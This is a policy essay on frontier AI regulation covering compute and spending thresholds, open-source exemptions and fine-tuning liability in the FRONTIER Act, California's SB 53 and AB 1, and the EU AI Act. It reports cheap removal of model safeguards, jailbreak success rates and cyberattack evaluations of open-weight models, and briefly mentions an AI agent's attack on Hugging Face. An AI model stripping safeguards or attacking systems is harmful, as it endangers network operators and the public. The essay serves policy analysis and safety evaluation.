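- **Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models.** These would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close international cooperation.
- **Stronger defences for critical infrastructure**, probably with help from frontier models. They support this one, but it prepares society for hazardous models without identifying them.

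The admission matters more now than it did in 2025, because DeepSeek has since let anyone download V4-Pro, which trailed the frontier by only months.

How much this objection matters depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want the law to help the government and the public learn about new risks before they become obvious, and the developers that spend the most on research are a sensible place to look for such risks. A law meant to find every model that poses a known danger needs a different trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept in an endnote that some duties might reasonably apply to any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but they advise caution because experts disagree about which capabilities those are and what would count as evidence of them.

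### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines research spending with compute and revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. One of the four, Scott Franklin, says that tying coverage to large research investments limits the bill to a handful of companies and spares "smaller innovators" unnecessary federal red tape (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

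The bill has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. All three require a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. The upper two also have financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties, in addition to those of the tier above in this table |
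|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent compliance audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

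For the large tier, these figures average about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending a year. SB 53 requires revenue above $500 million in a single year, so the federal tier would include developers with much lower revenue if they spend heavily.

The transparency report must cover the developer's risk assessments, which SB 53 requires only of large developers. However, Lori Trahan's office lists no separate duty for the lowest tier to carry out an assessment, so the duty as described is only to publish.

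Large developers have a firmer obligation. Their frameworks must explain how the developers assess catastrophic risk, and must meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could presumably require every framework to include certain kinds of test. Developers would then find it much harder to comply by promising little than they do under SB 53.

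In the yearly audit, the auditor certifies only that a large developer is following its own framework, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill. The verification organisation judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary every six months. It can see unredacted records at any time.

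Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore be acceptable at a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one.

If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. This emergency power covers frontier developers of every size. But a developer in the lowest tier has no verification organisation, so the government would depend on the developer's own incident reports or on warnings from outsiders.

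### Thresholds that can only rise

A developer has to pass both financial tests to enter either of the upper tiers. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the most demanding tier because it had no revenue yet. He would put a developer in that tier if it passed either test. This would also bring in a company with high revenue and a modest AI budget, but only if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few companies could do cheaply.

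King also objects that the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it. King wants that threshold to be adjustable in both directions, and would also let a model qualify through its benchmark scores.

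His objection is strong because the thresholds are meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a danger that first appeared just above 10²⁶ operations could spread to models well below the threshold before Congress had time to amend the law. A power only to raise the thresholds is better suited to keeping the number of covered companies small as budgets grow.

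The bill would also limit how states could address such gaps, barring them from imposing new obligations on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting at the frontier. According to Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

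The bill grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden state laws on model development more broadly. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. King has urged them to send it to the floor for a vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

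### California's AB 1

California may tighten its own law in the meantime. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that it is unclear whether the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent, were serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

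The bill would change both parts of SB 53's trigger. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, the compute threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same figure. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue.

Every frontier developer would have some duties, and large ones would have the strongest. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. These deadlines are much shorter than SB 53's. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

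AB 1 would also require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. This is a genuine testing duty, which SB 53 lacks. It would apply early enough to deal with a model that escapes or causes damage while its developer is still using it privately.

It is less clear which developers would have to do this assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office explicitly links the embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, but describes the assessment as a duty of "developers" in general. That wording suggests that small frontier developers would have to assess their models too, but the office also says that only some of the requirements apply to everyone, so this one may not.

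The lower threshold's effect on start-ups will depend largely on which developers have to assess their models. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, so the bill would cover some companies that SB 53 does not. If only large developers have to assess their models, these companies would mostly face reporting duties. If every frontier developer has to, a start-up with a $20 million budget might need to pay for tests of biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks before it could use its own model.

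The spending test would protect only some of these developers. At the same price, $100 million buys about 7×10²⁵ operations, so a developer that used more than this in a year would count as large from computing costs alone. The test therefore mainly helps developers whose models use one to seven times the threshold amount of compute, and the real range is narrower because salaries and failed experiments also cost money. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for its large tier is much more lenient. That sum would pay for seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations over three years, so a developer could train several frontier models and still be exempt from the heavier duties.

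Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 if legislators fix its technical problems, and he expects it to pass in a similar form. He notes that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. Much of that work happens inside companies before any release, so the rules on internal use would be especially important for this risk.

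### The four developers under the spending rules

The table below shows how Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger and the two bills would apply to the four imagined developers, assuming that each developer's yearly revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years and that the established company spends $5 billion a year on AI research.

| Developer | Yearly research spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 |
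|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $5 billion | Covered | Very large | Large |
| Funded start-up | $2 billion | Covered | Lowest tier | Large |
| Small open-weight lab | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but not large |
| University group | Far below every threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the three rules covers the university group, whose model used only a tenth of the compute in AB 1's threshold. Any plausible spending threshold low enough to cover the group would also cover a large part of academic computer science.

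AB 1 is the only one of the three that covers the small open-weight lab, whose model used 2×10²⁵ operations. The uncertainty about who must assess risk matters most for a developer like this, which gives its weights away but spends only half as much as a large developer under the bill.

The rules differ most in how they classify the start-up. It counts as a major developer under both Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger and AB 1, because it spends $2 billion a year, well above their thresholds. Over three years, it spends $6 billion, six times the FRONTIER Act's figure for the large tier, but earns only $30 million, less than the $50 million the Act requires. It therefore needs no safety framework or audit under the Act. The small lab, with $90 million of revenue over the same period, would meet the revenue requirement.

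King's amendment would not change this, because it concerns the top tier and the start-up's $6 billion in spending is below that tier's $10 billion threshold. To change this, Congress would have to let spending alone qualify a developer for the large tier as well. Otherwise the start-up could avoid the heavier federal duties for as long as its investors kept funding its research and it sold very little.

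## Open-source exemptions and the duties of those who modify open models

The EU's AI Act relaxes some of its rules for developers that release their models as open source. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, and SB 1047 had none either. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that it would make open releases impossible. Legislators also have to decide who must test an open model after somebody downloads and changes it.

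### What the EU exempts open models from

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build it into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights. An exempt provider based outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

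The European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for this in its July guidelines. Open models can help research and economic growth, and publishing the weights and architecture provides much of the transparency that the documentation would. The copyright duties remain because the weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

The exemption mostly saves open developers paperwork, because none of the waived duties requires testing. Exempt providers don't have to keep the technical documentation, which must describe how a provider tested its model and what it found. But the Act doesn't require closed models at this level to be tested for serious risks either.

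The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class, usually by exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are then not sufficient reason to excuse the provider. The provider must meet all the ordinary duties as well as the testing duties. This makes sense because published weights can partly replace a description of a model, but not a test of what it might do if misused.

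The Commission won't remove a model from the class because of safeguards the provider has added or plans to add. That is especially sensible for open models, since users can strip the safeguards out. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is less useful for open models, because the duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision, and by then other people may already have the weights.

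### What counts as free and open source

Many open-weight models aren't open source in the Act's sense. Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or share modified versions on similar terms. It can't restrict the model to research or non-commercial use, or require companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so those models appear not to qualify.

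The licence may still prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. Orrick lists this among the changes from the Commission's working paper. Such a prohibition won't stop a criminal who already has a copy of the model, though it may deter a company that worries about lawsuits.

The provider also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts several indirect charges as payment, such as making users buy support or showing advertisements on the only site that offers the model. The provider can sell optional services as long as the free version remains fully usable. Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish the training data.

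### SB 53 and the shutdown dispute over SB 1047

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) exempts small developers through its compute threshold and revenue test, whatever licence they use. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that posts a frontier model's weights online must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access.

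Some provisions do suit open releases. A large developer's framework must cover the security of its unreleased weights, but not of weights it has published. The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't miss the deadline if it never learns what somebody did with a downloaded copy.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Supporters of open models worried that only developers of closed models could do this, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. An amendment in June 2024 was meant to exclude models that a developer had licensed to the public at large, but its wording was hard to follow.

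The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed simpler language later that month. It would have let developers build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that ran the model, and would not have required them to shut down derivatives outside their control. The committee told the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

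Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI developers, objected in August that the bill limited the shutdown duty to derivatives the developer controlled but set no such limit for the covered model itself. The firm was right about the wording. A later text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, added the limit, so the developer had to be able to shut down only what it controlled.

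Andreessen Horowitz also argued that every model would need a kill switch, because nobody could know before training whether the bill would cover it. This objection was weaker because a developer could estimate both the compute and its rental price in advance.

The testing duty would have affected open releases more than closed ones. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to consider the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The developer of a closed model could have relied partly on filters and account checks, while an open developer would have had to show that the model was acceptable without them.

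*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, replied that a developer could open-source any covered model after appropriate safety tests. This was true, but those tests would have been harder to pass for an open model. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore partly right that the bill favoured closed models, but the reason was that their developers can still respond to a danger after release.

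### Openness, research and small size

An open-source exemption may protect openness itself, non-commercial research or small developers. A university that publishes a small model for free may qualify on all three grounds, so the three are easy to confuse.

| What the rule protects | EU AI Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | No documentation duties below the systemic-risk class | No exemption by licence | No exemption by licence; shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls |
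| Non-commercial research | Scientific and non-professional work excluded | No exemption | No exemption |
| Small size | Simpler ways to comply | Lighter duties at or below $500 million in revenue | Covered new models only if training cost more than $100 million |

Suppose the established company, with $20 billion in revenue, trains a second model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP and releases it under an open-source licence. The EU waives the documentation duties, even though the company could easily afford to comply. The waiver makes sense if the aim is to encourage openness, but not if it is to help small developers. If the company instead released its 5×10²⁶ FLOP model openly, it would not get the EU exemption and would have the heavier duties in California.

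A start-up that sells access to an open model is harder to classify. If it publishes its own model's weights under a suitable licence and charges for an optional hosted version, it can keep the EU exemption, because customers are free to run the model themselves. It loses the exemption if customers can reach the model only through its paid website. If it sells access to another company's model without significantly changing that model, the original developer normally remains responsible for the model, and the start-up has only the duties that apply to its own product.

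Suppose a university fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, a copy of one paragraph of the Act's preamble, exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from complying. The Act also defines supplying a model on the market as a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. The university therefore probably has no duties. However, if it licenses the model only for research, it does not qualify for the separate open-source exemption.

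A research exemption makes more sense for work inside a laboratory than for an open release. Once a university publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and use the model for purposes other than research. The academic research exemption in New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

In the EU, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines offer a rough test:

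compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

This applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Orrick notes that when the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

If an outsider doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

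| Original model | Training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (pre-training only) | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Small open-weight lab's model | 2×10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3×10²² FLOP |

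At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching the limit for the small lab's model would cost about $9 million. The substitute figures can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but one who can't find out or estimate the training compute is limited to about a ninetieth of that.

Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit must notify the Commission and take on the testing duties. For other models, the new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification.

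Some models may still have nobody responsible for testing them. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2×10²⁴. The total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, but the second company normally isn't the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider's own model never reached the threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns that the guidelines do not clearly define a model, so it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated.

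SB 1047 used fixed figures. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and had to test it. The cost of reaching the compute figure at $2 per chip-hour is:

(3×10²⁵ ÷ 1.44×10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $42 million

The $10 million condition would therefore have mattered only if the rental price fell below about 48 cents. The bill placed its testing duties on developers, whom it defined as people who had trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz nonetheless claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

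Below the thresholds, SB 1047 generally left the original developer responsible for reasonable precautions. However, the August text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap copies that most people would make, though the developer's testing procedure still had to consider the risks of fine-tuning.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for developers who modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used or intends to use. A company that spends 10²⁵ operations fine-tuning somebody else's open frontier model probably has no duties for the resulting model, even if the company earns billions. A regulator could dispute this, because the Act adds fine-tuning to the original training run when calculating a model's total compute. President Biden's order did not even specify whether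 fine-tuning counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes.

### How little computation can change a model

Removing a model's safeguards takes far too little compute to reach the threshold in any of these rules. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov reports stripping the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU. An A100 running at full speed can perform about 6×10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) in that time. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier would need more than three million times Volkov's compute to exceed a third of Meta's training compute.

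The California committee noticed the same mismatch in June 2024. It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of GPT-4's training tokens would be more than 20 million times that number. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much additional training.

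Adding a skill usually takes more compute, but still far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, takes about 8×10²⁰ FLOP. If Alibaba trained that Qwen model on as much text as it used for Qwen-2.5 72B, the original training took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. The one-third limit would then be about 1,500 times the compute needed for the distillation.

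The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and expects more to do so as people spend more compute on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle hold somebody responsible for a smaller modification that made a model much more dangerous, but its guidance gives modifiers little reason to expect this.

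A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold low enough to cover a modification that takes half an hour on a single chip would also cover hobbyists, students and almost every company that adapts a model for its own use. People who remove safeguards to cause harm are unlikely to notify a regulator anyway.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing more duties on the original developer instead. A law could require it to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. These measures can work when customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service, but not once anyone can download the weights. The original developer of an open model therefore needs to test it before release, both with its safeguards removed and after some further training on the hazardous task.

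### The arguments over exempting open models

Supporters of open models, including Andreessen Horowitz, argue that they deserve lighter rules because they increase competition and let governments and the public examine them. The firm adds that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups have to hire expensive outside counsel. The developer of an open model may also earn nothing from most of the model's users, which makes the cost of testing harder to recover.

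These arguments support different exemptions. The concern about legal costs is a reason to help small developers, whether their models are open or closed, but not companies with billions in revenue. The value of outside scrutiny is a reason not to discourage publication, and to waive documents that duplicate what the developer has published. Neither argument justifies letting a developer publish a potentially hazardous model without testing it.

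The main objection to exempting open models from testing is that it would relax the rules for releases that nobody can reverse. Supporters can reply that outsiders may find dangers the developer's own testers missed. This is an advantage, and a closed developer that shares little with outsiders may never learn about some of its model's faults. But outside researchers usually get the weights at the same time as everyone else, so their findings come too late to stop the release.

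A stronger reply is that a new open model may add little risk if people can already download a similar one. SB 1047 partly allowed for this, because it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A smaller open model could have counted as one of those sources. SB 53's exclusion is narrower because it applies only if the information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers on the grounds that another foundation model would give the same ones.

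SB 53's approach seems too strict for a near-copy of a widely available model, since withholding the copy would achieve little. But a developer can't tell whether its model adds anything dangerous without comparing it with the models people already have, so even the best argument for releasing an open model depends on testing it first.

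## Do size-based rules leave capable models untested?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. For him, the key question was whether to regulate AI systems based on their cost and amount of computation or on their actual risks.

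Newsom also complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a critical commentary, replied that nobody could enforce restrictions on the use of a system that its developer had built unsafely. This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because their developers can't see what most users do with them.

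The warning about smaller models is a better argument for a broader bill than for no bill, since the veto left the large models without a testing duty too. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. But the warning may still be right. As an argument for wider testing duties, it has four premises and a conclusion:

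1. Some developers below the size thresholds release models with hazardous capabilities.
2. No current law requires anyone to test those models.
3. Nobody tests them adequately anyway.
4. Testing them before release would change what developers release, or how they release it.
5. Testing duties should therefore reach these developers.

### Which open-weight releases the laws cover

The table below applies today's rules to eight open-weight releases, some of which came out before the rules took effect. The compute figures are estimates, mostly from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. According to AgentWiki, an online reference site, its successor K2.5 trained on 15 trillion tokens. If those were in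 addition to K2's, the total is about 5.9×10²⁴ FLOP. The revenue figure for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Weights available | Training compute (estimate) | Developer's finances | EU testing duty? | American state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4×10²⁴ FLOP | Private; funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer | No | Not covered |
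| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3×10²⁴ FLOP | Private; backed by Alibaba and other investors | No | Not covered |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.9×10²⁴ FLOP | As for K2 | No | Not covered |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP before post-training | As for R1 | Probably | Not covered |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Unknown | Listed company; revenue of $105 million in 2025 | Depends on compute | Basic duties at most |
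| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Probably 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | As for K2 | Probably | Almost certainly not covered |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | By September 2026 | Unknown | As for GLM-5.2 | Depends on compute | Basic duties at most |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 4.3×10²⁴ FLOP before post-training | As for R1 | Probably not | Not covered |

The range for K3 is a guess based on its 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pre-training took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold in pre-training alone.

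The premise that no law requires testing is therefore wrong in the EU for at least one of these models, and probably for two, if their developers offer them there. It is right for the American states, because none of the three state laws would make any of these developers test its model. The six models with compute estimates fall outside those laws because they are below 10²⁶ operations, whatever their developers' revenue. California's law would not cover them even without its $500 million revenue test.

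Z.ai is the company most likely to benefit from the revenue test. Its 2025 revenue of $105 million is about a fifth of the state laws' threshold, so it would have only the basic duties no matter how much compute it used. But investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, its revenue will pass $500 million in 2028, so it could not become a "large frontier developer" under SB 53 before January 2029.

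California's AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would probably cover K3 and perhaps V4-Pro. R1, K2, K2.5 and most likely V4.1-Flash would remain below it.

### Evidence of hazardous capabilities

The best evidence that such models can be dangerous comes from a hacking test. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given initial access. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

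GLM-5.3 appears to be better than the older GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) gives the scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.2 never.

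One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that its rival's free model is dangerous. But other testers reached similar conclusions. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing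 attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These results support the first premise for cyberattacks, although none of them shows that a model could cause the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were accurate, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone.

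The models also don't fit Newsom's description well. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and all eight are general-purpose models. They are small only in that their training compute was below the American thresholds. A specialised biological model might fit his description better, but these evaluations didn't include one.

### Who tested the models, and when

An adequate test of an open-weight model takes place before release, covers each serious hazard and assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. On the public evidence, none of the eight releases clearly had such a test.

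Developers differ greatly in how much they publish. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards, or how well the model resists hijacking by hidden instructions. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but nobody outside the company can rely on them.

Z.ai published more about GLM-5.3, largely as a selling point. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Z.ai had therefore measured a hazardous ability before release, but it doesn't seem to have responded with strong safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded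 models. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

Governments have tested several of the most prominent open-weight models without any law requiring the developer to cooperate. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. The drawback is that the results come after the model's release. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, in the month it came out and published the results the month after. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has now tested K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

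| Model | Evaluator | Results published | Main cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 days after the weights | Solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges; GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | At least 22 days after | Scored 21% on developing exploits; Mythos Preview scored 57% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 4 days before | Completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
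| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | About a month after | Matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks |

Even these tests may understate what an attacker could do. CAISI left the models' built-in safeguards on when it measured their capabilities. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested in July, so it thinks its results are slightly low.

The premise that nobody tests these models adequately is therefore largely right. Skilled evaluators examine the best-known ones, but usually after people can already download them, and mostly for hacking risks.

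### Whether testing changes what developers release

K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of an open-weight developer changing a model because of its hazards. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software as post-training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

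Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

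The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at this than the one it replaced. AISI later found that it matches Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which also suggests that the cuts left most of the ability in place. Testing changed how Moonshot trained the model, but Moonshot still released a strong hacking model to the public.

The other cases are weaker:

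- **Kimi K3:** The British and American testers reported on 23 July that its safeguards hadn't prevented it from attempting attacks. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the planned date. But the report also placed K3 well behind the leading models, so a worse result might have had more effect.
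- **GLM-5.3:** Z.ai first gave the model only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Within about six weeks the weights were public. The partners had some time to fix flaws, though the company may also have had commercial reasons for the delay.
- **Claude Mythos Preview:** Anthropic restricted this model to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. It is the strongest example of a hazard changing a release, but Anthropic is a large developer of closed models and could still earn money from restricted access.

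This makes the claim that testing would change releases the weakest premise in the argument. It is also essential to it, because a test averts harm only if somebody acts on the result. The simple calculation of when testing is worthwhile can include this. If *q* is the probability that a bad result leads somebody to prevent the harm, and *H* is the harm from an untested release, testing is worth its cost when:

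*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

In the earlier example, a test was worth up to $1 million if every bad result led to prevention. If only one in ten did, the test would be worth up to $100,000.

Legislators can increase *q* by attaching consequences to test results, as SB 1047 would have done by banning unreasonably risky releases. Publishing the results some weeks before releasing the weights could also help, because software companies and network operators would have time to prepare even if the developer changed nothing.

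### Do larger developers provide enough warning?

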